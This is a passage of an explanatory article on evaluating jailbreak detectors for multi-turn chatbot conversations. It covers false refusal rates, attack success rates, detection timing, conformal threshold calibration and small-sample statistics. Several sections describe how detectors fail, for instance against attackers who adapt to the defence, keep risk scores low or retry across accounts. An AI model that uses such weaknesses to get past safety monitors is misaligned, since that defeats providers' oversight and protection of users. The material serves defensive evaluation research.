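| Qwen3Guard | 52.4% | 9.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, single turns | 43.8% | 28.4% | 19.7% | 17.3% |

Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, has the highest ASR of the four at 1% FRR and the lowest at 15%. A vendor could compare Qwen3Guard at 15% FRR with WildGuard at 1% and report that Qwen3Guard lets through a third as many attacks. When both are at 1%, Qwen3Guard lets through seven times as many. Comparing them at the same FRR prevents this, but the ranking still depends on which FRR the researchers pick. The most useful FRR is the one the provider would accept in practice, and 5% would be very high for a public chatbot.

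Low FRRs are hard to measure. This dataset has 208 harmless test conversations, so a 1% FRR means stopping about two of them and a 5% FRR means stopping about ten. If a detector stops ten, its true FRR could plausibly be from about 3% to 9% (calculated). To show with 95% confidence that a detector's FRR is below 0.05%, a tester would need about 6,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

Some detectors give only a verdict, with no score to compare against a threshold. GPT-4.1, when used as a detector, answers "safe" or "unsafe". It stopped no harmless conversations, so Zhang and colleagues set Conf-Guard's threshold to stop none either. On the same dataset, GPT-4.1 let through 59.1% of attacks and Conf-Guard let through 7.7%.

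### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all conversations that a detector labels correctly, doesn't show how many of its errors are missed attacks and how many are false alarms. Qiu and Li's replay test, published in November 2026, included 568 attack conversations and 328 harmless ones. One detector, a conventional classifier, flagged all 896, so its accuracy was 63.39% even though it raised a false alarm on every harmless conversation.

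The rival method, which measures whether a text is closer to typical harmful or harmless examples, reached 89.29% accuracy when given all the user's messages so far. Even so, it missed 24 attacks and stopped 72 harmless conversations, an FRR of 21.95% (95% interval about 18% to 27%). Both counts are calculated from the published rates.

The method wrongly stopped 72 (45%) of the 160 harmless conversations that contained harmful or toxic words, and none of the other 168. Its FRR therefore depends on the mix of these two kinds of conversation in the test, and could range from zero to 45%.

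The classifier scored 63.39% when it received requests turn by turn, but it was right 95.31% of the time when it received each request as one complete prompt, and it then flagged 10.67% of the harmless prompts. Qiu and Li had chosen its threshold on complete prompts and kept it for the turn-by-turn replay, where a single flagged turn was enough to stop the conversation. Both methods used the same trained text encoder, and with an earlier version of it, the classifier had scored higher in the replay, with 87.61% against 83.48%. The final result is therefore stronger evidence that a threshold can transfer badly to a new setting than that one method is better at separating attacks from harmless conversations. Comparing the two methods at the same FRR would have avoided this problem.

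Accuracy also depends on how common attacks are. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate.

### False alarms in long conversations

A detector that checks every turn has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer conversation. If each harmless turn has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *T* harmless turns is 1 − 0.99^*T*.

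| Turns | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 18.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% |

A detector that wrongly flags one harmless turn in 100 would interrupt nearly one in five harmless 20-turn conversations. To keep the FRR at 5% over 20 turns, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.26% of harmless turns.

False alarms, like a judge's mistakes, are probably not independent. A novelist asking about poisons may set off the detector at every turn, while someone planning a holiday never does. A false-alarm rate of 1% per turn could therefore mean an FRR anywhere from 1% to 20% in 20-turn conversations, depending on how much the alarms cluster, so testers have to measure the FRR directly on harmless conversations of realistic length.

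For every attack in its datasets, *SafeDream* used GPT-4o to write a harmless conversation on the same topic with a similar number of turns. This stops a detector from succeeding just by recognising long conversations or sensitive topics. But *SafeDream* also used three safety classifiers to check the harmless conversations, and replaced any that a classifier flagged. That removed the kind of harmless conversation most likely to cause a false alarm, so the measured FRR is probably too low.

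### When attacks are rare

Test sets often contain roughly as many attacks as harmless conversations. Attackers may be very rare among a chatbot's real users, in which case even a low FRR produces far more false alarms than true ones.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks with an FRR of 5%. In 10,000 conversations, it will catch 0.9 attacks on average and stop 5% of the other 9,999, or about 500. There are therefore about 555 false alarms for each true one. In general,

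false alarms per true alarm = FRR × (1 − share of attacks) ÷ (detection rate × share of attacks)

| FRR | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 555 |
| 1% | 111 |
| 0.1% | 11 |
| 0.05% | 6 |

The last row uses the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported for Anthropic's newer filters, but the 90% and one-in-10,000 figures are still assumptions. In a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless conversations, the detector with the 5% FRR would raise 18 true alarms for each false one.

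How much these false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. Ending 555 harmless conversations for each attack stopped would annoy a lot of people. If the alarm only sends the conversation to a slower, more careful check, a 5% FRR may be acceptable. If that second check confirmed 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about six false alarms would remain for each true one (calculated).

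### Whether the alarm comes in time

An alarm after the harmful reply may help a provider investigate, but the user already has the answer. In the bookshop example, the chatbot reveals the murderer at turn 3. A detector that checks the third message or the draft of the third reply can still prevent this, but one that first reacts at turn 4 is too late, even though it correctly identifies the conversation as an attack.

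Some defences have a delay built in. The method in *THRD* (2026) checks some of the model's replies, but only after the user has received them, so the verdict takes effect only from the next turn. Conf-Guard can either check the user's message before the model writes anything, which saves computation, or wait for the reply and withhold it if necessary.

The researchers behind *SafeDream* proposed a measure of timing in April 2026, which they call detection lead:

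lead = turn of the first harmful reply − turn of the first alarm

The detector scores the conversation after each user message and before the reply. Its lead is the number of turns between the alarm and the last point at which an alarm would have been in time. A lead of 1 means the alarm came one turn earlier than necessary, a lead of zero is still in time, and a negative lead is too late.

The detector combines the running sum with a form of look-ahead.

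1. A small network compresses the target model's internal activity into a summary of how safe the conversation is at that point.
2. Another part turns the summary into a risk, which goes into the running sum.
3. If the sum is close to the threshold but hasn't reached it, the detector simulates 16 short continuations, eight with messages sampled from known attacks and eight with harmless ones.
4. If the simulated attacks raise the sum much more than the harmless continuations do, the detector raises the alarm early.

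The average lead was between 1.06 and 1.20 turns on three datasets, with FRRs from 6.6% to 8.0%. On the largest dataset, WildGuard had an average lead of −0.53 turns and an FRR of 22.4%. The best rival on that dataset was TARS, which trains the target model itself to reason about safety. It had a lead of 0.38 turns, but a lower FRR of 5.9%.

The average lead can be positive even when some alarms come too late. Leads of 3, 3 and −3 average 1, although in the third attack the user got the harmful reply before the alarm. The formula also gives no value for an attack that never triggers an alarm, and the *SafeDream* detector missed 11.3% of attacks on the largest dataset. A test could also report the share of attacks stopped in time, which is easier to interpret.

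The result also depends heavily on which reply counts as the first harmful one. *SafeDream* uses the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers flag. The table shows how the average lead on the largest dataset changes with this rule.

| First harmful reply | *SafeDream* | TARS | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one classifier flags it | −1.53 | −2.28 | −3.17 |
| Two of three flag it | 1.11 | 0.38 | −0.53 |
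| All three flag it | 1.54 | 0.81 | −0.12 |

The alarms come at the same turns in every row, and only the definition of harm changes. The *SafeDream* detector is the earliest under all three definitions, so the comparison between methods looks fairly solid. The claim that it warns more than a turn in advance is weaker, because its lead becomes negative under the broadest definition, which requires a flag from only one classifier. The classifiers also assess each reply without the earlier conversation, so they would probably miss the reply about the doctor's life sentence and mark the first harmful reply too late. This would make a detector's lead look longer than it was.

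An example in the Conf-Guard paper shows how hard it can be to say when the harm in a conversation begins. A user talks to a chatbot about sports rivalries for six turns. At turn 2, the user asks how teams and their fans have unsettled opponents, and the chatbot mentions fireworks outside a hotel and a coach who turned off the visitors' hot water. By turn 5, the user is asking how to spread private or fabricated information about a player. Conf-Guard stopped the conversation at turn 2, and most of the other classifiers reacted at turn 5 or 6. The machine label for the reply at turn 2 is "jailbreak", so by that label those classifiers were three or four turns late. But many sports fans would ask the same question, and a reader who thinks the harm starts at turn 5 would say that Conf-Guard stopped the conversation while it was still innocent.

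### The cost of stopping too early

A detector that stops every conversation at the first message has the longest lead possible. Lead, like the ASR, is therefore only meaningful together with the FRR. *SafeDream* reports results with parts of its detector removed one at a time, and those on the largest dataset show the trade-off.

| Version | Attacks caught | Average lead | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
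| Full detector | 88.7% | 1.11 | 7.9% |
| No running sum | 93.8% | 1.49 | 13.8% |
| No look-ahead | 75.4% | 0.53 | 10.2% |
| Look-ahead with simulated attacks only | 86.2% | 1.01 | 25.6% |

Without the look-ahead, the detector did worse on all three measures, which is good evidence that the look-ahead helps. The evidence for the running sum is less clear. Without it, the detector caught more attacks, and earlier, but also stopped more harmless conversations. A higher threshold might have brought the FRR back to 7.9% while keeping most of those gains, but we can't tell from the table because the versions have different FRRs.

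The FRR does not measure when a detector stops a conversation. Suppose two detectors each stop 5% of harmless 20-turn conversations, one at turn 2 and the other at turn 19. Their FRRs are equal, but the first cuts off nearly the whole conversation for the users it stops.

The detector in *One Turn Too Late*, a paper from ICML 2026, aims to stop a conversation at the earliest turn where the next reply, together with everything before it, would give the user enough to cause harm. The researchers built a dataset that labels this turn and includes matching harmless conversations for each attack, so a test on it can penalise stopping too early as well as too late.

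### A large test without timing

Many tests leave out timing altogether. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Zscaler published *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, which presents a detector that summarises each message separately and then compares the summaries. On 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1% of jailbreaks with an FRR of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, tested for comparison, caught 78.3% with an FRR of 5.8%. The new detector was better on both measures, so this comparison does not need matched thresholds.

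The sampling error is small, since 8,182 harmless conversations give a 95% interval for the FRR of about 2.5% to 3.2% (calculated). The origin of the data adds more uncertainty. Most of the harmless conversations came from published collections such as WildChat and ShareGPT, and the researchers added synthetic ones structured like attacks. The jailbreaks also came from a mix of published and synthetic sources. In some of those collections only successful attempts count as jailbreaks, while in others all attempts do, so the 92.1% doesn't imply an ASR of 7.9%.

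The researchers trained the detector on 98,626 other conversations and removed test conversations that shared, for example, a first or last user message with the training set, which prevents the detector from recognising exact copies. But four collections supplied harmless conversations for both training and testing, so the detector had already learned what harmless conversations from those sources look like. The paper's description of the test as out-of-distribution therefore seems generous.

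In the main results, the detector scores each conversation once, using all the text up to the last user message. A provider would have to run it at every turn to stop an attack in time, and each run could raise a false alarm. If ten checks were independent, an FRR of 2.8% per check would become 24.7% for the whole conversation. The real increase is probably much smaller, because successive checks read nearly the same text. It is also unclear how well a detector trained on complete conversations would judge unfinished ones.

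The paper reports that 95.9% of the detector's alarms were correct. That figure comes from a test set in which 42% of the conversations were jailbreaks. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, the same error rates would make 0.3% of alarms correct, or about 304 false alarms for each true one (calculated).

### How Conf-Guard limits the attack success rate

ASR at 5% FRR is the share of attacks that succeed when the threshold is set to give an FRR of 5%. With Conf-Guard, the provider instead chooses γ, the share of attacks to block, and the method sets a threshold that achieves it. That threshold then determines the FRR.

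The stopping rule is the usual one. The detector computes a risk score from the conversation so far, and stops the conversation the first time the score reaches the threshold. (Zhang and colleagues use scores in which low means suspicious, but reversing the sign changes nothing.) When the detector checks replies before the user gets them, it blocks an attack if the score reaches the threshold no later than the first harmful reply. So for each attack, only one number matters:

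peak = highest risk score up to and including the first harmful reply

An attack counts as blocked if its peak is at or above the threshold, or if the target model refuses it throughout.

To set the threshold, the provider needs a calibration set of *n* attack conversations with a label on the first harmful reply in each.

1. Compute the peak of each attack.
2. Sort the peaks from highest to lowest.
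3. Calculate *k* = (*n* + 1) × γ and round it up to a whole number.
4. Set the threshold equal to the *k*-th highest peak.

The guarantee is that the next attack will succeed with a probability of at most 1 − γ.

For *n* = 19 and γ = 95%, *k* is 19, so the threshold is the lowest of the 19 peaks. A twentieth attack gets through only if its peak is lower still. If it comes from the same source as the others, each of the 20 attacks is equally likely to have the lowest peak, so the new one gets through with a probability of 1 in 20, or 5%. By the same argument, for any *n*, the detector blocks the new attack if its peak is among the *k* highest of all *n* + 1 peaks. This has a probability of *k* ÷ (*n* + 1), and *k* was chosen to make that at least γ. The argument doesn't depend on how good the score is or what the attacks look like.

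### How many calibration attacks a guarantee needs

The method can't set a useful threshold if *k* is larger than *n*, because there is no twentieth peak among 19. It then has to stop every conversation. A non-trivial guarantee therefore requires

(*n* + 1) × γ ≤ *n*, or γ ≤ *n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

Rearranged, *n* must be at least γ ÷ (1 − γ).

| Share of attacks to block | Minimum number of calibration attacks |
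|---|---|
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

Using the minimum makes the threshold depend only on the least suspicious of the 19 attacks, so a single unusually subtle attack could push the FRR very high.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the provider might have collected. If many providers each calibrated with their own 19 attacks, about 38% of them would have a true ASR above 5%, and one in 20 would have an ASR above 14.6% (calculated, assuming no tied scores). With 416 attacks, the number in most of the Conf-Guard datasets, the true ASR would usually be between 3% and 7%. Zhang and colleagues also tried calibration sets of 5 to 100 attacks. Their results varied less as the sets grew, but the improvement soon levelled off.

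### What the guarantee assumes

The argument holds only if the calibration attacks and the new attack are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Turns within a conversation don't have to be independent, and the attacker may adapt to the target's replies. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a developer who picks attackers at random from a fixed pool and asks each to do their best. The next attacker picked from that pool is then exchangeable with the earlier ones.

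Real attackers invent new methods, and they may study the defence and look for conversations that keep its score low. An attack designed after calibration to get past this detector is not exchangeable with earlier attacks, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Zhang and colleagues name new jailbreak techniques as a limitation. When they calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, the guarantee held in most but not all cases.

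The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, so the score has to be good enough to keep them at an acceptable level. Zhang and colleagues combined two scores. One is an existing classifier's estimate that the turn is a jailbreak. The other uses numerical representations of meaning to measure how far the turn is from the five most similar turns in a reference set of harmless conversations. On the GPT dataset with the compliant target, the combination cut Llama Guard 3's ASR at 5% FRR from 28.4% to 9.6%, but against Gemini with its normal refusals, the ASR rose from 22.6% to 32.2%.

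The best version reached a γ of 97.0% at 5% FRR on the compliant GPT dataset, but only 85.5% on the compliant Gemini dataset and a much lower one on conversations built from human-written attacks. To block 95% of the Gemini attacks, a provider would have had to accept more false alarms. These values of γ come from looking at the false alarms in the test data, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a provider should fix γ in advance, according to how much risk it can tolerate.

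The second score, which is based on distance from familiar harmless turns, probably raised fewer false alarms on this benchmark than it would in practice. In the four fully simulated datasets, a language model played the attacker, using one of 13 strategies on one of ten topics. The same model also wrote the harmless conversations, with instructions to ask for information on one of those topics. Zhang and colleagues put 832 harmless conversations in the reference set and used separate ones for the test. But both groups came from the same model with the same instructions, so they must resemble each other more than real users' conversations do.

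### When the attacker can start again

A per-conversation guarantee gives less protection against an attacker who can start new conversations. If a detector blocks 95% of attack conversations and the attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. To keep that chance down to 5%, the detector would have to block 99.74% of attack conversations, and a guarantee at that level needs at least 390 calibration attacks (calculated). Real attempts are rarely independent, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

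A provider doesn't have to allow 20 attempts, because it can limit or ban accounts that keep triggering the detector. Banning an account after three blocked conversations cuts the chance that it succeeds from 64% to 14%. This works well for a chatbot that runs on the provider's own servers if new accounts are hard to get, since an attacker with seven accounts gets 21 attempts. It doesn't work for a model that anyone can download.

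Bans also make false alarms more serious. With an FRR of 5% and independent alarms, an ordinary user who has 100 conversations has an 88% chance of at least three false alarms, enough for a ban. With an FRR of 0.05%, the chance is about one in 50,000. False alarms probably cluster among certain users, so the novelist who writes about poisons would still face a much higher risk than that.

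## What a small preliminary study can establish

Conf-Guard's tests used a few hundred conversations each, and many defences first appear with much less evidence. Researchers often publish a small study before they have the money or data for a full one, and call its results preliminary. How much a reader can learn from such a study depends on what it reports and how many independent attacks it contains.

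### Temporal Context Awareness

Kulkarni and Namer (2025), in *Temporal Context Awareness*, proposed a detector that keeps a running risk score for each conversation. They describe its testing as "preliminary evaluations on simulated adversarial scenarios". The score after turn *t* is

R(t) = α × R(t − 1) + β × I(t) + γ × P(t)

Here I(t) rates how harmful the user's intent seems at that turn, P(t) is the risk from suspicious patterns in the conversation, and α, β and γ are weights. The detector warns at a score of 1.65 and blocks at 2.475.

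Kulkarni and Namer work through one attack in detail. It scored 2.12 on the first turn and 3.256 on the second, enough for a warning and then a block. If the weights add up to one and the score starts at zero, these figures imply weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 (calculated). Intent ratings of 4 and then 5, with a pattern risk of 0.6 both times, give exactly the published scores:

0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.12

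0.3 × 2.12 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 3.256

Anyone can use these weights to work out how the detector would treat other conversations. The table covers conversations with the same intent rating on every turn and no pattern risk.

| Intent rating | Score at turn 1 | Score at turn 2 | Highest score the conversation can reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.43 | No warning |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.95 | 2.14 | Warning at turn 2, never a block |
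| 4 | 2.00 | 2.60 | 2.86 | Block at turn 2 |
| 5 | 2.50 | – | 3.57 | Block at turn 1 |

The detector therefore stops any conversation rated 4 on two successive turns. The formula has no term for the user's identity or reasons, so unless the ratings take these into account, the detector will stop a lecturer in computer security as quickly as an attacker. An attacker whose messages all rate 3 can continue indefinitely, because the score keeps only 30% of its previous value at each turn and never rises high enough to trigger a block. With the running sum in *SafeDream*, repeated ratings of 3 could eventually trigger one.

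The worked example doesn't show that the running score helps. The first message contributed only 0.636 to the second message's score. Without it, the second message would have scored 2.62, still high enough to be blocked. The first message may also have influenced the ratings of the second, but one example can't show that it did.

The evaluation data has 156 rows, mostly from MHJ, a dataset of jailbreaks written by people. Kulkarni and Namer give no overall detection rate for it, although one would have been informative. For example, if each row were a conversation and the detector had flagged 125 of them, the true detection rate would probably be between 73% and 86% (calculated).

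They also report no results on harmless conversations, so the false refusal rate (FRR) is unknown. They don't compare the new method with a baseline, such as another detector or the target model's own refusals, so it is unclear what the method adds. The attacker also could not adapt to the detector's warnings and blocks.

Kulkarni and Namer report several other limits, including that setting the weights or thresholds wrong by 10% to 15% could cause too many false alarms or let dangerous attacks through. The formula makes this plausible. If the blocking threshold is 15% higher, the detector blocks a conversation rated 4 throughout at turn 5 instead of turn 2. If it is 15% lower, the detector blocks a conversation rated 3 throughout at turn 4, instead of never (calculated).

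Kulkarni and Namer add that they did not test other languages and that teaching or research on security could trigger false alarms. They say a new detection component takes one to three days to write but two to four weeks to calibrate. They suggest the system might warn or block in only 2% to 5% of exchanges. If these interventions were independent, between 18% and 40% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one (calculated).

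### Fifteen conversations with three models

Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, published the ADVERSA study in March 2026. It tests models rather than a detector, and it reports its results in much more detail. The attacker was a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to write jailbreaks. It pursued five objectives against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with one conversation of up to ten turns for each pairing of objective and model. The same three models scored each reply from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if at least two of them gave a reply 4 or more. The attacker never received the scores.

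Four of the 15 attacks succeeded. Three succeeded on the first turn, and the fourth succeeded on the second, after GPT-5.2 refused and the attacker presented the request differently. The other 11 conversations reached the ten-turn limit.

The attacker refused to write a message three times, always in conversations with Gemini. The five Gemini conversations had 41 turns in total (calculated from their average length), so about 7% of attack turns were lost, rather than the three out of ten possible turns that Owiredu-Ashley describes. The attacker had lost track of its objective in 30-turn trial runs, so Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to ten turns and instructed the attacker not to copy the target's tone.

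The attack success rate (ASR) was 26.7%, but a sample of 15 leaves a lot of room for chance. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a version that works well for small samples. With *n* attacks, an observed success rate *p* and *z* = 1.96, it is

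[*p* + *z*² ÷ (2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ (4*n*²))] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

The intervals below are calculated from the published counts.

| Target model | Successful attacks | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 12% to 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 20% | 4% to 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 4% to 62% |
| All three | 4 of 15 | 26.7% | 11% to 52% |

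Claude's ASR is twice that of the other two models, but this is no evidence of which model is safer. The split of 2, 1 and 1 is the most even way to divide four successes among three models. With five conversations per model, even 4 successes against 1 would not be a significant difference by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts (p = 0.21). A significant difference would require a gap of at least four successes, such as 4 against 0.

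The results by type of harm are just as fragile. Owiredu-Ashley reports that misinformation was the easiest category and privacy violations the hardest, in the same order for all three models. But the attack on GPT-5.2 failed on the misinformation objective and succeeded on the social engineering one. No attack succeeded after turn 2, but this is also weak evidence that persistence doesn't help. With 11 conversations, it is compatible with a success rate of up to 24% over the remaining eight turns (calculated).

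Owiredu-Ashley warns that the paper's percentages have no statistical significance and that none of its findings is a stable property of any model. Owiredu-Ashley also notes that the attacker was trained only on single messages and that each model judged its own replies. A planned study of 6,000 conversations was too expensive to run. The conversation logs and the judges' reasons are public, except for the attack prompts, so other researchers can check much of the work.

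### What a small sample can rule out

Many researchers calculate a margin of error with a simpler formula, the one Conley and Chang used for Cisco's tests. It works well for thousands of attacks but badly for a few. If all 20 attacks in a test fail, the ASR is 0% and the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 20 failures don't prove that no attack could succeed.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals are wrong by simulating 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all true rates as equally likely and updates on the results.

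In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for small yes-or-no samples. The accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. ADVERSA just meets that minimum as a whole, but its results for each model do not. Readers of most studies have to calculate the intervals themselves, since only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics, according to a survey that Arawjo cites.

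When every attack fails, there is a simple way to find the highest plausible ASR. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

highest plausible ASR = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ *n*)

| Attacks, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible ASR |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A vendor's detector that stopped all 20 test attacks could therefore still let through one attack in seven. For larger samples, 3 ÷ *n* gives almost the same answer.

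### How many conversations a comparison needs

Comparing two defences takes more data than measuring one, because both results are uncertain. The usual way to plan such a test is to choose a difference worth detecting, then find the sample size that gives an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. This chance is called the power of the test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this calculation for two proportions. A common version of the formula for the number of conversations per defence is

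*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842 × √(*p1*(1 − *p1*) + *p2*(1 − *p2*))]² ÷ (*p1* − *p2*)²

where *p1* and *p2* are the two true rates and *p* is their average.

| True ASRs of the two defences | Conversations needed per defence (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 60% and 12% | 15 |
| 50% and 25% | 58 |
| 20% and 10% | 199 |
| 10% and 5% | 435 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,319 |

The formula is only a rough guide for samples as small as the 15 in the first row, but the table shows why small studies can detect a dramatic improvement and not a modest one. In every other row the ASR halves. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes a sample forty times larger than detecting a fall from 50% to 25%, so tests have to get larger as defences improve.

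Common test sets are too small for the lower rows of the table. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that these sets typically contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some studies use as few as 40. Even with 150 attacks, 75 successes give a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the success rate. Beyer and colleagues add that the real uncertainty is probably greater, because a model's replies vary and future attacks will differ from those in the test.

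Testing both defences on the same objectives can reduce the number of objectives needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. If two defences' results are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5 across objectives, this method halves the variance of the difference between them, so a test needs about half as many objectives (calculated from Miller's formula). It requires no extra testing, but researchers have to record the result for each objective, not just the two totals.

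### Many conversations about few objectives

All these calculations assume that conversations are independent. But objectives differ in difficulty, so conversations that share an objective tend to succeed or fail together, and each extra conversation on the same objective adds less information than an independent one would.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluation:

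design effect = 1 + ρ × (*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the average number of conversations per objective, and ρ is the correlation between the results of conversations with the same objective. ρ is zero if knowing one result doesn't help to predict another, and one if all conversations with the same objective have the same result. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the number of independent conversations that would provide the same information.

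Suppose researchers run 600 conversations, 10 for each of 60 objectives, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so the 600 conversations give about as much information as 109 independent ones. At an ASR of 20%, the margin of error is 7.5 points, instead of the 3.2 points it would be if all 600 were independent. The table shows how the same correlation affects other designs.

| Objectives | Conversations per objective | Total conversations | Equivalent independent conversations |
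|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 109 |
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 119 |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 10 |

Running ten times as many conversations on the same 60 objectives adds almost nothing. The last row shows how informative the planned ADVERSA study would have been for each model if its 6,000 conversations had used the original five objectives. It would have measured results on those five very precisely but revealed little about any others.

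Real evaluations show effects of this size. Miller analysed a reading test in which several questions share a passage, and found that the standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, was 3.05 times as large once the calculation accounted for this grouping. On another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, treated repeated trials under the same conditions as groups. This widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1, roughly the effect of cutting the sample to one sixteenth of its size.

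Some repetition is still useful, because a single conversation may succeed or fail by luck. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, asking it four times cuts it by half, and further repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds. After a few conversations per objective, a tester gains more by adding new objectives than by repeating the old ones.

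Statistical corrections for grouping also need enough groups. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50. With 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a Bayesian model of the groups was reliable for small grouped samples, but the simple and corrected intervals were not. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, also advocate explicit statistical models. These can estimate how difficult each item is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source.

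### Errors that a larger sample repeats

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If a test is biased in the defence's favour, running more conversations of the same kind narrows the interval around a wrong estimate.

A small study can understate the FRR if it sets the threshold on the test data. Suppose a team has 20 harmless conversations and sets the threshold just above their highest score. The measured FRR is zero. But a new harmless conversation from the same source has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring higher than all 20, so the true FRR will average 4.8% (calculated). With 200 conversations, the average would fall to 0.5%, but only for users who write like those in the test. False alarms among other users, such as novelists or security lecturers, could remain as common as before.

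Trying many versions of a detector and reporting the best one has a similar effect. Suppose a team tests 20 versions on the same 100 attacks, and every version has a true miss rate of 20%. If their results are independent, the best version will miss only about 13% on average, and the team may believe it has found an improvement. With 1,000 attacks, the best would miss about 18% (both figures are calculated), so a larger test reduces the effect of luck. A larger test doesn't help if the best version scored best because it suits the wording of those particular attacks. The team would have to test its chosen version again on new attacks, preferably from another source. Arawjo notes that tools for building judges rarely separate the data used for tuning from the data used for checking.

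*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much the source of the data matters. Fomin trained detectors to recognise malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity, using 105,000 examples from 18 datasets. In the standard test, Fomin tested the detectors on new examples from the same datasets. In a stricter test, Fomin trained them on all but one dataset, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

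The measure was AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 99.6% in the standard test and 91.2% in the stricter one. The detector therefore ranked a harmless prompt above an attack 22 times as often in the stricter test (calculated). Across four models, the gap in AUC between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

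Fomin also trained a classifier to tell which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. A detector can therefore do well by associating one dataset's style with attacks and another's with harmless prompts. None of the standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap. The study covers individual prompts, but the main *SafeDream* dataset comes from a single attack framework, which creates the same risk for conversations.

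The same problem can affect a simulated attacker. Owiredu-Ashley drew both ADVERSA's test objectives and the attacker's training data from the same three public collections. The attacker may have been trained on the test objectives, so its early successes could be a poor guide to how it would do on others.

A large sample can also consist of the wrong objectives, and adding more of the same kind would not make its ASR more meaningful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published jailbreak study. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, answering two would clearly be allowed, and answering the other seven would be borderline. A chatbot that answered all ten would have an ASR of 100% in that category, mostly for replies that its developer might not object to.

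Technical settings can also shift results by more than the margin of error. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B using several reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as prompt formatting and the model's numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they removed the system message, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation.

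### The failures nobody publishes

Readers usually hear about the defences that seemed to work. If 40 teams each test a useless defence, about one will find a statistically significant improvement by chance. If only that team publishes, its paper will look the same as a paper about a real improvement. Selection also happens within a paper. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. *evalci* therefore adjusts its p-values for every comparison the researchers ran, including those they might prefer not to report.

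Selective publication also exaggerates real effects, especially in small studies. Suppose a detector cuts the ASR from 10% to 5%, and many teams test it with 50 conversations with the detector and 50 without. By Fisher's exact test, the smallest significant improvement is six successful attacks without the detector and none with it. Every team that finds a significant improvement will therefore report a fall of at least 12 points, more than double the true fall of five (calculated). Larger studies would exaggerate less, but combining many small published studies would not remove the error, because the disappointing results would still be missing.

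### What a pilot is good for

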